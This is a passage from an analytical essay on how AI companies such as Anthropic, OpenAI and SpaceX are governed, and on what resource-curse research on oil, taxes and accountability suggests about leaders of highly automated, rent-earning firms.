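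Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that this legal form lets directors pursue a public mission and the interests of people the company affects, along with shareholders' profits. Anthropic also created a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and tried to insulate its trustees from any financial interest in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some of the directors.

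*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Trust can now appoint and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. The founders together hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the choice of the other three directors. Boards normally hire and fire chief executives, so the Trust's four directors could in principle remove Anthropic's chief executive even if the founders objected.

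Much depends on the trustees. The Trust is meant to have only five, and the founders helped select the first ones. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He also hadn't seen anything in the company's prospectus that explicitly required managers to defer to the board on decisions such as releasing a dangerous model.

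Changing the structure would take substantial agreement among several parties. In the original 2023 design, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. If that provision still applies, the founders can block such a change with their 50.1 per cent, but they would need the votes of many other shareholders to make one.

OpenAI also became a public benefit corporation, in October 2025. A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 per cent of it and can appoint and remove all its directors. Bracy (2026) explains in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that this control comes from a special "Class N" share, so the Foundation could sell its entire 26 per cent and still control the board. A Foundation committee can also halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds.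 Unless the committee steps in, chief executive Sam Altman or his designee decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, which makes it harder for the charity to act as an independent check. But Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

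A charity has no shareholders to vote out its directors. California's attorney general attached conditions to the 2025 restructuring and, according to Bracy, is still investigating OpenAI. Other outsiders have less influence. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, reports that Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued to have Altman removed and the restructuring undone. A judge dismissed the case after the jury found he had filed too late.

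At SpaceX, Musk's majority in one class of shares lets him block his own removal. Company law usually requires a class of shareholders to approve changes that take away its rights, so he can probably block any change to this arrangement too.

| Company | Who can remove the chief executive | Who chooses them | Who could change the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The board | The Trust appoints four directors, and the founders' votes decide the other three | Several parties together, probably including the founders |
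| OpenAI | The board | The OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation, within the conditions California set |
| SpaceX | Holders of one class of shares | Musk owns most of the class | Probably nobody without Musk's consent |

A large rent would test these arrangements in different ways. Musk wouldn't have to win anyone over to stay in charge of SpaceX. The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI would have a reason to influence trustees or charity directors, and they would need to persuade far fewer people than a Norwegian minister would have had to.

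Outsiders would also need to know what was happening inside the companies. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to judge how well a company is governed because it doesn't have to make much public. A stock market listing normally forces a company to disclose more, but Bracy writes that the US securities regulator has proposed requiring less disclosure from companies that list at higher valuations.

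### OpenAI's board dispute of November 2023

OpenAI's board has already tested its formal power to dismiss the company's leader. On 17 November 2023 the board, which was then the board of the controlling charity, fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. An independent review later attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety.

The board had the authority to fire Altman, but it depended on people who wanted him back. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and its supplier of computing power, offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him. If the board had stood by its decision, it could have been left running a company with almost no employees. Four days after the dismissal, OpenAI agreed to take Altman back, and most of the directors who had removed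 him left the board.

OpenAI's employees used their bargaining power to protect the chief executive from the only body that could legally dismiss him, whereas Drago and Laine expect such power to restrain the people at the top. The employees had more than one possible motive, since many were loyal to Altman and the crisis threatened a planned sale of staff shares that valued the company at about $86 billion.

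Suppose AI systems had already been doing nearly all of OpenAI's work. The employees' threat to leave would have put little pressure on the board, and Microsoft couldn't have rebuilt the company by hiring them. But the board would still have needed Microsoft's computers to run the models, so Altman's dismissal might have failed anyway. If OpenAI had also owned its computers and funded itself, the board's decision would probably have stood, provided that Altman couldn't keep control of the systems after he was fired.

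Automation could have made OpenAI's leader easier to remove. At SpaceX it would make Musk harder to remove, because he already holds the formal power and employees are among the few people who can make his decisions impractical, by refusing to work. In both companies, the outcome depends more on whom the rules favour as the staff matter less.

Those rules can change after the money starts to arrive. According to Aprill, OpenAI's earlier restructuring proposals would have left the charity mainly giving out grants, with little meaningful control over the business. She thinks the settlement with California offers stronger protection. Norway adopted its constitution in 1814, long before it had oil money. But OpenAI was already earning billions of dollars a year when its leaders helped negotiate its current rules.

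## Does oil income make governments less accountable?

Writers who fear AI income and those who trust good rules to contain it mostly agree that oil money can change how a country is governed. But political scientists have disputed this since 2001, largely because it is hard to know which countries to compare.

### Countries with and without oil

The early evidence came from case studies of the Middle East, where nearly every oil-rich government had been authoritarian since independence. A scholar who looks only at those countries can't separate the effect of oil from that of religion, culture or colonial history. Ross therefore collected figures for 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored their governments from 0 for a complete autocracy to 10 for a full democracy, and measured oil by fuel exports as a percentage of GDP.

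He used regression, a statistical method that estimates how the score varies with oil while holding other differences between countries constant. He allowed for income per head, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the country's score five years earlier. Because he included the earlier score, the regression mainly measures how much a country's score changed over five years.

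Each percentage point of GDP in fuel exports lowered the score by about 0.035 points. In the mid-1990s, fuel exports came to about 45 per cent of GDP in Angola, Nigeria and Kuwait, enough to lower each country's score by about 1.5 points. Exports of other minerals lowered it slightly more for the same share of GDP. Exports of food and other farm products did not lower it, as one would expect if rent causes the harm.

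Oil also makes a country richer, and richer countries tend to be more democratic, so the extra income partly offsets oil's negative effect on democracy. Ross imagines a country of 20 million people with an income of $800 a head that discovers a field producing $10 billion of oil a year. The economy grows from $16 billion to $26 billion, and oil makes up 38 per cent of it. On Ross's estimates, the oil lowers the democracy score by about 1.3 points after five years and the extra income raises it by about 0.4, for a net loss of 0.9. The same field would lower the score of a country with an income of $8,000 a head by only 0.16 points. Ross sees this as consistent with the lack of visible harm to democracy in Britain, Norway and the United States.

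When Ross allowed for the possibility that the Arabian Peninsula is undemocratic for reasons unrelated to oil, the estimated effect of oil fell by about 60 per cent. It was still statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce an effect so large.

### How oil might weaken democracy

Ross tested three explanations, including the repression effect and a rentier effect. The rentier effect combines low taxes and patronage with what he calls group formation, meaning that a government with enough money can keep people from organising independently of it.

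His third explanation, the modernisation effect, works through the workforce rather than the government. Countries usually grow rich by moving people into industry and services, where they acquire specialised skills. According to the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, these skills improve their "bargaining power against elites". A country that grows rich from oil may never develop such a workforce.

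If oil weakens democracy by letting governments tax less, then among countries with similar taxes, oil should make less difference. So Ross added taxes to his regression to see whether the estimated effect of oil shrank. He did the same with measures of the other explanations:

| Explanation | What Ross added | Its own link with democracy | Estimated effect of oil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentier effect | Share of revenue from personal and corporate taxes | Positive | 17 per cent smaller |
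| Rentier effect | Government consumption as a share of GDP | Negative | 7 per cent smaller |
| Rentier effect | Size of government relative to the economy | Negative | Unchanged |
| Repression effect | Military spending as a share of national income | Negative but weak | 6 per cent smaller |
| Repression effect | Military personnel as a share of the labour force | Negative | 7 per cent larger |

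Accounting for taxes reduced the estimated effect of oil the most, but more than four-fifths of it remained. The link between taxes and democracy also faded when Ross looked two or three years ahead instead of one, which suggests that people respond to a tax rise quickly or not at all. As for repression, oil exporters spent more on their armed forces, but exporters of other minerals spent less and were still undemocratic.

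The evidence on modernisation is mixed. Countries with a larger share of workers in industry were more democratic, while schooling, life expectancy and city living made no clear difference. But Ross found only weak signs that oil kept people out of industrial and service jobs, and he had employment figures for just 76 countries. He described all these tests as suggestive.

Modernisation is the closest of the three explanations to Drago and Laine's worry about staff. Ross's evidence is weakest on whether oil leaves a country with few skilled workers. That doubt doesn't apply to an automated AI company, which has few by definition. It is still uncertain whether skilled employees make a chief executive more accountable in the way that skilled workers may make a government more democratic.

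### Comparing each country with itself

Oil producers may differ from other countries in ways that researchers cannot fully control for. Suppose two countries each export $5 billion of oil a year. The first has had corrupt courts for a century, which have driven away other business, so its GDP is only $10 billion. The second has a GDP of $100 billion. Oil exports are 50 per cent of GDP in the first country and 5 per cent in the second, and the first is also less democratic. A researcher might blame oil for the weaker democracy, although the corrupt courts caused both that and the high ratio of oil exports to GDP.

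For *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo assembled records going back to 1800 and essentially compared each country with itself at other times. This technique, called country fixed effects, removes the influence of anything about a country that never changes, such as its location or colonial past. If there is a political resource curse, a rise in a country's oil income should make it less democratic than it usually is.

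Haber and Menaldo did not find that more oil income went with less democracy. Andersen and Ross later reran the main regression on the same 163 countries and also found that more oil income went with slightly more democracy. Haber and Menaldo also plotted the histories of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. Resource income and democracy moved in opposite directions in only eight of them. In 19, resource income and democracy rose and fell together, which Haber and Menaldo called a "resource blessing". The other 26 had no clear pattern.

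Ross had already reported, in a footnote to his own article, that oil lost its statistical significance when he used fixed effects. So did almost every other variable in his regression, including religion and OECD membership, so the result may have more to do with how little these variables change within a country over 27 years than with oil.

### The change around 1980

Andersen and Ross replied that most of those two centuries provide no evidence about the effects of oil. No country produced a barrel between 1800 and 1860. As late as 1949, only four countries produced at least $100 worth of oil per person, in 2007 dollars, compared with 49 in 2006. Until governments took over their oil industries in the 1970s, most of the rent went to foreign companies rather than to rulers.

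Andersen and Ross also objected to judging oil's effects only from the histories of oil producers. Those countries became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil democratized much faster. Looking only at oil producers could therefore make oil seem harmless even if it had slowed their democratization.

Their simplest evidence is the percentage chance, in any one year, of a transition to democracy:

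| Period | Countries without significant oil | Countries producing over $100 of oil per head |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67 | 1.74 |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70 | 1.56 |

Small yearly differences add up. Over 22 years at the later rates, a dictatorship without oil would have a 56 per cent chance of becoming a democracy, compared with 29 per cent for one with oil. For countries producing over $500 of oil per head, the yearly rate of transition to democracy after 1980 was 0.74 per cent, or about 15 per cent over 22 years.

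The rate of democratisation among oil producers hardly changed after 1980, while the rate among other countries more than doubled. The gap grew because oil producers mostly missed a wave of democratisation, not because oil started turning countries into dictatorships.

Andersen and Ross then repeated Haber and Menaldo's regressions, with fixed effects, but let the effect of oil change around 1980. They found that the effect became negative, though its size depends a good deal on the method and the year chosen for the change. In one version, an extra $2,618 of oil income per head lowers the democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years if the effect is assumed to change in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is assumed to change in 1984. Even after 1984, oil accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation in oil producers' scores over time.

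The timing fits the idea that oil became harmful once governments controlled the rent. But oil prices had also just risen sharply, and many oil producers are in the Middle East, where countries may have failed to democratise for other reasons. The regressions account for the spread of democracy within regions, which makes the regional explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Andersen and Ross say they can't prove that nationalisation was the cause, because the records of when it happened aren't reliable enough.

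### Dictatorships that don't publish figures

Researchers usually discard any record with a missing figure. Dictatorships publish less about their economies than democracies do, so this practice removes many of the governments most relevant to a study of oil and autocracy. *The Missing Dimension of the Political Resource Curse Debate* (Lall 2017) reanalysed several well-known studies to measure how much this practice had distorted their results.

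He filled the gaps using multiple imputation. A computer replaces each missing figure with several plausible values, estimated from the known figures, and repeats the analysis with each set. If the answers vary a lot, the final result becomes less certain, so the guesses aren't treated as facts.

Missing data had exaggerated Ross's original result. Forty per cent of his oil figures were missing, and 42 of 157 countries had dropped out of the analysis. Many of the excluded records came from autocracies with little or no oil, which are evidence against the idea that oil causes autocracy. When Lall filled the gaps, the estimated effect of oil shrank to about a fifth of its former size. When he also allowed for differences between regions, he could no longer distinguish the effect from zero.

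The missing data had biased Haber and Menaldo's results in the other direction. Their main analysis left out 33 oil-producing autocracies, including every major producer that had never become a democracy. Adding those countries back eliminated the apparent benefit of oil and increased Andersen and Ross's estimate of its harm after 1980 by more than a third.

Ross's 2001 regressions are therefore weak evidence today, although his conclusion holds up fairly well for the period since 1980. Lall's method also has a weakness. About two in five records in his version of Haber and Menaldo's main regression contained at least one filled-in figure. If a government hides its accounts because its officials are stealing the oil money, the accounts of more open governments may be a poor guide to the missing figures.

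Lall also checked a study by Kristopher Ramsay, who used a different method to separate cause from effect. Ramsay looked at 48 oil producers between 1968 and 2002 and used natural disasters elsewhere, which can raise the oil price but have no obvious influence on a distant country's politics. Higher oil income from this source still went with less democracy, and the result changed little when Lall filled the gaps in the data. Haber and Menaldo had objected that the largest exporters respond to such disasters by pumping more, so the extra income depends partly on what kind of producer a country is.

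### Less democratic, or less likely to become a democracy

A ruler can use oil money to keep a country from becoming more democratic without making it less democratic. Suppose a dictatorship scores 2 out of 10 on a measure of democracy and would have reached 8 within a decade if the ruler hadn't been able to buy off the opposition with oil money. Instead, it stays at 2. Someone who looked only at the change in its score might conclude that oil had no effect.

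Smith and Waldner made a similar distinction between oil making a government less democratic and oil helping an existing autocracy last. Wiens, Poast and Clark (2014), in *The Political Resource Curse*, argue that rentier state theory mostly predicts the second effect. Oil removes pressures that might have led to reform, so it should lower an autocracy's chance of becoming a democracy, whether or not its democracy score falls. Most earlier studies, including Ross's and Haber and Menaldo's main regressions, measured oil's effect on that score.

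The number of changes from autocracy to democracy depends heavily on how a change is defined. Wiens and colleagues count 121 in their data. They would have counted 3,537 if they had followed some earlier researchers in including any rise of three points on a scale from −10 to 10.

Wiens and colleagues studied 166 countries between 1816 and 2006 and estimated the effect of resource income separately for autocracies and democracies. Resources made up about 4 per cent of Egypt's GDP on average. Doubling that share in a similar autocracy would lower its chance of being a democracy the next year by about 24 per cent, for example from 5 per cent to 3.8 per cent. In Saudi Arabia, where the average share was 35 per cent, raising it by a tenth would lower the chance by 12 per cent.

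The effect builds up if the extra income lasts. If Egypt's resource share rose permanently by a quarter, the country would be nearly a third less likely to be a democracy ten years later.

They chose not to use fixed effects. For a yes-or-no outcome such as being a democracy, fixed effects discard every country whose outcome never changes. In their data, 58 countries were always autocracies and 25 were always democracies, so the technique would have removed half the sample, including the most durable oil autocracies. Without fixed effects, lasting differences between countries might again distort the result, which was Haber and Menaldo's original complaint. A standard statistical check found no sign of this distortion, but that doesn't prove there was none.

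### Whether oil also undermines democracies

Wiens and colleagues found that the amount a democracy earned from resources had no appreciable effect on its chance of surviving. They had expected this wherever strong institutions existed before the resource income.

Lall reached a different conclusion, partly from the data in Ross's 2012 book *The Oil Curse*, which cover 174 countries from 1960. In those data, oil makes dictatorships less likely to become democracies and democracies more likely to collapse. A tenfold rise in oil income per head raises a democracy's odds of failing in a given year by about a third, so a 2 per cent risk would become about 2.6 per cent.

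Ross's explanation is that oil helps whoever is in office. In a dictatorship, that protects the dictator. In a democracy, a leader can use the money to cut taxes and raise spending, then use the resulting popularity to remove limits on their own power.

Lall suggests that oil may endanger only poor democracies, because the effect was statistically significant below an income of $5,000 a head but not above it. But the estimated effect was about the same size in both groups, and slightly larger in the richer one. The estimate for richer democracies was far less precise, perhaps because they so rarely fail. These figures therefore don't show whether rich democracies are safe from the effects of oil.

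Oil may also protect particular rulers as well as the type of government. Joseph Wright, Erica Frantz and Barbara Geddes studied 280 dictatorships between 1945 and 2010. When a country's oil income rose, its rulers became less likely to lose power to another dictatorship. This result held up in Lall's reanalysis, but he found no clear effect before 1981.

### What happens when the oil runs down

If oil money makes governments less accountable, losing it should make them more accountable. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, followed 36 countries whose oil and gas output per head peaked and then declined for at least ten years. They aligned the countries by peak year rather than calendar year and compared democracy scores before and after the peak.

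Before the peak, the scores followed the general trend among these oil producers. Fifteen years after it, they were about 9 points above that trend, on a scale of 0 to 100. The gain was about 13 points for countries that peaked after 1980 and about 8 points for those that peaked earlier, though the 8-point gain could be due to chance. In the later group, the six largest producers gained about 20 points and the 16 smaller ones about 14, but with so few countries that difference could also be due to chance.

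This is some of the best evidence that oil itself matters. The year of a country's peak depends on the geology of many separate fields, as well as on prices and policy, so neither a ruler nor the opposition can easily predict it. Andersen and colleagues also found the intermediate changes one would expect if oil income mattered. Government revenue began to fall about a year after the peak, and was lower by about 10 per cent of GDP after a decade. Protests for democracy became more common and elections more competitive over the first six or seven years, but state violence fell sharply only after ten.

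The gain in democracy looks smaller in comparison with countries that have no oil. Countries whose oil peaked after 1980 had been falling further behind those countries until the peak. The gap then stopped growing, but it remained large. A sudden loss of revenue from any source can also bring down a government by making people poorer.

Masi and Ricciuti found that democracy fell behind after a country's oil discoveries peaked, which seems to contradict this study. But a country usually pumps the most oil years after it finds the most. Many rulers in their study probably had growing oil income for much of the time after discoveries peaked.

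### What the evidence can lend to the company case

The best-supported finding is that, since about 1980, oil has helped people who already hold nearly all the power keep it. The closest match among AI companies is one like SpaceX, whose leader nobody can remove without his consent. Such a leader might still have to give up some control to raise money, for example by granting new investors a say in large decisions, but would never need their money if the company collected a large rent.

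Nobody would see any loss of accountability in that case. No board would lose a vote and no rule would change, so a researcher who scored the company's governance each year would keep finding the same low score. To see the effect, the researcher would have to compare the company with similar ones that still needed outside money and count how many of their founders gave up control.

The evidence is less useful for companies whose boards can dismiss the chief executive, as at Anthropic and OpenAI. If Wiens and colleagues are right about democracies, rent would leave those boards as strong as before, but if Lall is right, it could help chief executives win over the people who are supposed to hold them accountable. In the data from Ross's book, democracies that had lasted longer were less likely to fail, but OpenAI's present rules are too new for that to be much reassurance.

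The size of the effect is also a reason for caution. Even in the period when oil mattered most, it explains little of why some oil states became more democratic than others. Part of its effect may come from paying for soldiers and police, which a company leader can't do. The analogy to companies depends on taxes having a real effect, because they are the closest thing in these studies to a leader's dependence on other people, but taxes account for only a modest part of the difference in Ross's tests.

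Better dates for when governments took control of their oil could settle much of the dispute about autocracies. Andersen and Ross used one turning point for the whole world, but governments took control in different years, and often over five or ten years. If researchers could establish when each government began to receive most of the rent, they could check whether its chance of becoming a democracy fell behind then. If it did, while similar countries whose oil money still went to foreign companies kept democratising, that would be strong evidence that the rent was responsible. If all of them fell behind around 1980, whoever received the money, the cause would more likely be something else about that period.

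The dispute about democracies will be harder to settle, because few rich democracies have collapsed. Researchers may learn more from smaller changes, for example by checking whether leaders with new oil money weaken courts, auditors or the press while elections continue. Weakening these checks is also closer to what a chief executive could do to a board without formally abolishing any of its powers.

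## Does paying taxes make people demand more of those in power?

The analogy with AI companies depends on the claim that people who fund a leader keep watch on that leader, and lose the wish or the ability to do so once the leader no longer needs their money. Statistics about whole countries can't show what taxpayers themselves do, but researchers have tested the claim more directly by comparing neighbourhoods that tax collectors visited with ones they hadn't reached, by giving people different accounts of where public money comes from, and by following towns whose income rose for different reasons.

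Paying taxes could give people more say in two ways, which the analogy tends to merge. It may give them motivation, because people may care more about money that came out of their own pockets. It may also give them leverage, if they can withhold the money until they get something for it. A pensioner who paid tax for forty years and now owes none may be furious about waste but has no taxes to withhold. A factory that pays a tenth of a town's taxes has plenty of leverage even if its owners never look at the town's accounts.

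In the earlier worked example, the leader accepts oversight if the chance of a walkout multiplied by the resulting loss exceeds 20. Staff motivation affects the chance, and leverage is the size of the loss. If a walkout would cause a loss of 70, the leader accepts oversight once the chance passes about 29 per cent, so a small rise in motivation that lifts the chance from 25 to 30 per cent could change the decision. Once automation has cut the loss to 10, the leader refuses oversight even if a walkout is certain.

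### A tax campaign in Kananga

Before 2016, hardly any household in the Congolese city of Kananga paid property tax. Owners were supposed to pay at the tax ministry, but the government did not enforce this. That year the provincial government began sending collectors door to door, and it chose at random which of the city's 356 neighbourhoods they would visit first. Weigel (2020), in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, compared the neighbourhoods visited first with those not yet visited.

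The collectors wrote a tax number on the wall of each house, asked the owner for the money and printed a receipt. In the neighbourhoods they visited, 11.6 per cent of owners paid, compared with 0.1 per cent elsewhere. Residents across the city could then attend public meetings with officials about taxes and spending, or leave an anonymous assessment of the government in a box in the city centre. About 21 per cent of people in the taxed neighbourhoods did at least one of these, which was roughly 5 percentage points, or 31 per cent, more than in the other neighbourhoods.

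Taking part cost the average participant about a day's household income, counting lost time and the fare for a motorcycle taxi. An average of eight months after the collectors' visits, the effect showed no sign of fading.

Weigel found that households the collectors had registered were about 4 percentage points more likely to take part than households the collectors had missed, whether or not the registered households paid. If paying had made people feel entitled to something in return, those who paid should have taken part more than those who didn't, but Weigel found no such difference.

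Weigel thinks bargaining explains this best. A household with a number on its wall can expect to be asked for money again, so it has a reason to state its terms before agreeing to pay. About a third of the comments at the meetings explicitly tied future payment to better government. One resident complained that officials had done nothing about the erosion threatening local neighbourhoods and asked, "so why should we pay?"

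He also points out that 86 per cent of the participants from taxed neighbourhoods had avoided paying, but that is close to the rate among all owners there, about 88 per cent. Payers were about as active as everyone else. This is a problem for the bargaining explanation, because payers had already handed over the money they might have withheld. They could still refuse the next bill, though, so they kept some leverage.

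The campaign may also have changed what people believed about the government. Residents of taxed neighbourhoods thought that more of their neighbours paid and that officials stole less of the money. People have more reason to lobby a government that has money to spend. Alvarado, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Public Resources and Accountability*, cite the experiment as evidence for this explanation. Weigel gives it some weight but notes that people living across the street from a taxed neighbourhood, who could have watched the collectors, were no more active than people further away. Households that had several visits also took part no more than those that had one.

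The experiment shows that asking people for money can make them more demanding even when few of them pay. Weigel didn't study the government's response, so the experiment doesn't show whether residents got what they demanded. Their leverage was limited, since property tax made up just under 5 per cent of the province's revenue even after the campaign.

Everyone who receives a tax bill may start to demand more of the government, but only some of them pay. Weigel suggests that governments may therefore prefer taxes that people don't notice, such as those hidden in the price of goods. For a similar reason, a company leader could choose to pay staff in cash instead of shares, since owning shares might encourage them to read the company's accounts.

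### Taxes, windfalls and spending figures in Indonesia

Residents of Kananga received a real tax bill they could refuse to pay, so that experiment tested motivation and leverage together. An experiment in Blora, an oil and gas district on Java, came closer to testing motivation alone. For *Keeping the Public Purse*, Paler (2013) sent canvassers to the homes of 1,863 adults in the months before an election for district head.

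Participants were paid for their time. Some got 10,000 rupiah, about a dollar, and kept all of it. The canvasser then laid out another 10,000 rupiah to represent the district's budget and explained that 8,000 of it came from central government transfers, natural resources and other windfalls. Others got 14,000 rupiah, and the canvasser took back 4,000 as a simulated tax and added 6,000 from other sources to make up the same budget. Both groups ended up with 10,000 rupiah, but the taxed group had held the extra 4,000 before losing it. Psychologists have found that people mind a loss more than they mind missing out on a gain of the same size.

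Nobody could refuse this tax, so it gave people no leverage over the district. According to Alvarado and colleagues, Paler found no evidence that the tax made people feel more powerful by reminding them that the government relied on taxpayers.

Half of the people in each group also learned how the district had spent its money. Only about 30 per cent of the budget had gone directly on programmes and services for citizens, much less than most people had believed. The other half heard unrelated facts about the district. Afterwards, the canvassers asked whether people wanted to learn more about how the district managed its budget. The percentages who did come from Paler's (2012) *How Revenue and Information Shape Citizen Political Behavior*, the dissertation that contains an earlier version of the article:

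| | Reminded of windfalls | Paid the simulated tax |
|---|---|---|
| Heard unrelated facts | 73% | 77% |
| Learned how the district spent its money | 79% | 85% |

Overall, the tax raised interest by 5 percentage points. The spending figures raised it slightly more, and by about the same amount whether or not people had paid the tax. News of misused money also made both groups think worse of the government to about the same extent, although Paler had predicted that it would provoke taxpayers more because it was partly their own money.

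Canvassers also left each person a postcard addressed to the district government, with boxes to tick to express satisfaction or ask the government to do a better job. People could return it to a mailbox about ten minutes' walk away. The tax didn't make people more likely to return the card, but it made them 6 percentage points more likely to use it to criticise the government. Alvarado and colleagues report that this difference appeared only among people who hadn't seen the spending figures.

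Publishing accounts might therefore give people much of the motivation to demand more of their leaders that taxes do. This could help in a company where nobody feels that they are paying for anything, but somebody has to make the leaders publish the accounts, and leaders who need no one's money have less reason to agree.

The experiment may understate the effect of taxation. In the previous year, 93 per cent of the households had paid some real tax, so it mostly compared taxpayers reminded of taxes with taxpayers reminded of oil and transfers. People who have never paid tax, as in some Gulf states, might differ more from taxpayers. On the other hand, telling a canvasser that one is interested in the budget takes no effort, and the tax had no effect on whether people made the short walk to the mailbox.

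### Whose money people think it is

Paler traced the effect of the tax in her study partly to a stronger feeling that the budget belonged to the citizens. If that feeling drives the effect, people might monitor oil money as closely as tax money once they thought of it as theirs. Brandon de la Cuesta, Lucy Martin, Helen Milner and Daniel Nielson make this argument in *Owning It* (2022), drawing on laboratory-style experiments in Ghana and Uganda and a national survey experiment in Uganda.

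Alvarado and colleagues report that participants in their laboratory-style experiments became more willing to punish a leader's spending decisions when they felt more strongly that the money was their own. The researchers also strengthened this feeling in the national survey, but respondents overall did no more to hold leaders accountable, and an effect appeared in only one subgroup.

Making people feel that they owned oil money also took considerable effort. The researchers told them how much the country had received, what their village's share and their own would have been, and what it could have bought, then asked them to plan how they would have spent it. Even so, only heads of households felt more ownership as a result. Only telling people that the oil belonged to the whole nation had no effect.

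Alvarado and colleagues ran a similar test in Peru, where the state passes part of mining companies' income tax to the areas around the mines. Officials there already describe this money in speeches as compensation for local people. The researchers chose four districts in which mining money and local taxes brought in similar amounts, so they could truthfully tell people that a budget of a given size came from either source. In 2024, interviewers read different versions of this information to 1,950 people. Some versions added that the taxes came from villagers like them, or that the mining money was meant to compensate people like them.

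People felt slightly more ownership of tax money than of mining money, by 0.13 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Emphasising that the money was theirs increased this feeling by about 0.15 points, but only for tax money and only among people who knew they paid at least two kinds of tax. In the group given no information about the budget, 42 per cent thought they had paid no tax in the past year.

The emphasis on ownership had no overall effect on what people demanded of their local government. Alvarado and colleagues then looked only at those who had heard the tax version and said they felt some ownership of the budget. These people were 0.17 standard deviations more interested in monitoring the government, but no more willing to sign a request for a public meeting with the mayor or to pay a small sum to send the mayor a message. Even the effect on monitoring is doubtful, because the researchers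 hadn't planned this comparison, and people who feel that public money is theirs may take more interest in it anyway.

Among the few people who paid to send the mayor a message, those who had heard about taxes were, surprisingly, more likely to ask for something for themselves or their own community than those who had heard about mining money. This is weak evidence because the comparison included only 65 people, but it fits the familiar attitude that someone who has paid in expects to get something out. A feeling of ownership might lead people to demand more without leading them to demand better government.

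An online experiment by Hoem Sjursen found that taxation made people more willing to punish an unfair leader only if they had earned the money and held it before it was taxed. If this holds outside the experiment, it would be hard to recreate the effect of taxes by telling citizens, or a company's former staff, that they own a distant fund.

None of these experiments on ownership gave people anything they could withhold, so they test people's motivation to make demands of leaders, not their leverage. The evidence for motivation is modest. People who pay, or feel that they own the money, take somewhat more interest in how leaders spend it, but they rarely do much more about it.

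### What Colombian towns got for their money

Accountability also requires leaders to behave differently. *Sources of Revenue and Government Performance* (Martínez, 2016) studies this by comparing two ways the income of 969 Colombian municipalities rose between 2005 and 2011.

The first source of revenue was the property tax. The law requires a national agency to revalue all the property in a municipality every five years. Each revaluation raises the tax due. In towns, revaluations came more than eleven years apart on average, mainly because of the agency's own schedule, so the timing of the increases in tax revenue had little to do with local politics. The second source was oil royalties, which rose and fell with the world price of oil, over which Colombia has hardly any influence.

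An extra 10,000 pesos per person in property tax, about 2 per cent of the average municipality's revenue, raised school enrolment by 1.4 per cent and improved an index of water quality by 14 per cent. A property revaluation also made a municipality 3 percentage points more likely to provide health insurance to all its poor residents and 7.6 percentage points more likely to have drinkable water. Infant mortality didn't change. The same amount of oil royalties had almost no effect on schools, health insurance or water, and the effects of property tax were at least ten times as large.

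The comparison should have favoured oil, because the law required municipalities to spend at least three-quarters of their royalties on education, health and water until they met certain targets, which most of them hadn't. They could spend most of their property tax as they liked. The oil towns weren't simply worse run, since a rise in property tax improved services there too. Martínez also found little sign that they were saving the royalties or investing them in projects whose benefits would come later.

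Some of the oil money seems to have encouraged misconduct. When royalties rose, mayors and senior officials were more likely to be prosecuted by a national watchdog, removed from their posts and banned from politics. Residents may have been watching less closely, but the national authorities could still punish a mayor. A company leader with a large new income could likewise be punished for misconduct, as long as the courts and regulators did their work.

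It isn't clear how the property tax led to better services. Martínez shows that two explanations would fit. Taxes may make voters better informed about how much money the mayor has, or make them care more about it. Protests about public services increased with property tax revenue and decreased with royalties, but the difference could be due to chance. Residents' power to withhold the property tax seems less likely to be the whole explanation, because the tax supplied only about 4 per cent of the average municipality's revenue.

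Oil money can also replace taxes. A working paper by the economist Brigitte Castaneda Rodriguez and others studies Colombia's 2012 change in how it shared out royalties. Municipalities that gained royalties collected less tax and ended up with about the same income as before, while those that lost royalties collected more tax. If Martínez is right about how royalties and taxes differ, the municipalities that gained royalties may have had worse services on the same budget.

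### Oil, aid and any other money that isn't tax

The Colombian results suggest that it matters whether a government's money comes from taxes, but they don't show whether oil differs from other nontax sources. Governments also receive foreign aid and profits from state companies, and nontax revenue as a whole made up about a quarter of government revenue worldwide between 1973 and 2001. Morrison (2009), in *Oil, Nontax Revenue, and the Redistributional Foundations of Regime Stability*, argues that nontax revenue from any source has the same effect of keeping the existing system of government in place, whether democracy or dictatorship.

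Morrison's explanation starts from who might overthrow each kind of government. In a dictatorship, the threat comes from ordinary citizens who want a larger share of the country's wealth, and a ruler with outside income can spend more on them. In a democracy, it comes from rich people who object to high taxes and might support a coup, and a government with outside income can tax them less. He found both patterns in the data, along with fewer changes between dictatorship and democracy, regardless of where the outside income came from.

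Morrison's result for democracies conflicts with Lall's reanalysis, which found evidence that oil makes democracies more likely to collapse. Morrison could include only countries and years with the necessary government finance figures, so missing data may affect his results too.

In Morrison's account, people who could threaten the government keep the power to do so but have less reason to use it. Outside income reduces their motivation because the government gives them more or takes less from them, rather than because they have stopped paying taxes. A company leader could similarly keep shareholders quiet with large dividends. The shareholders would still have their votes and might start using them if the dividends stopped.

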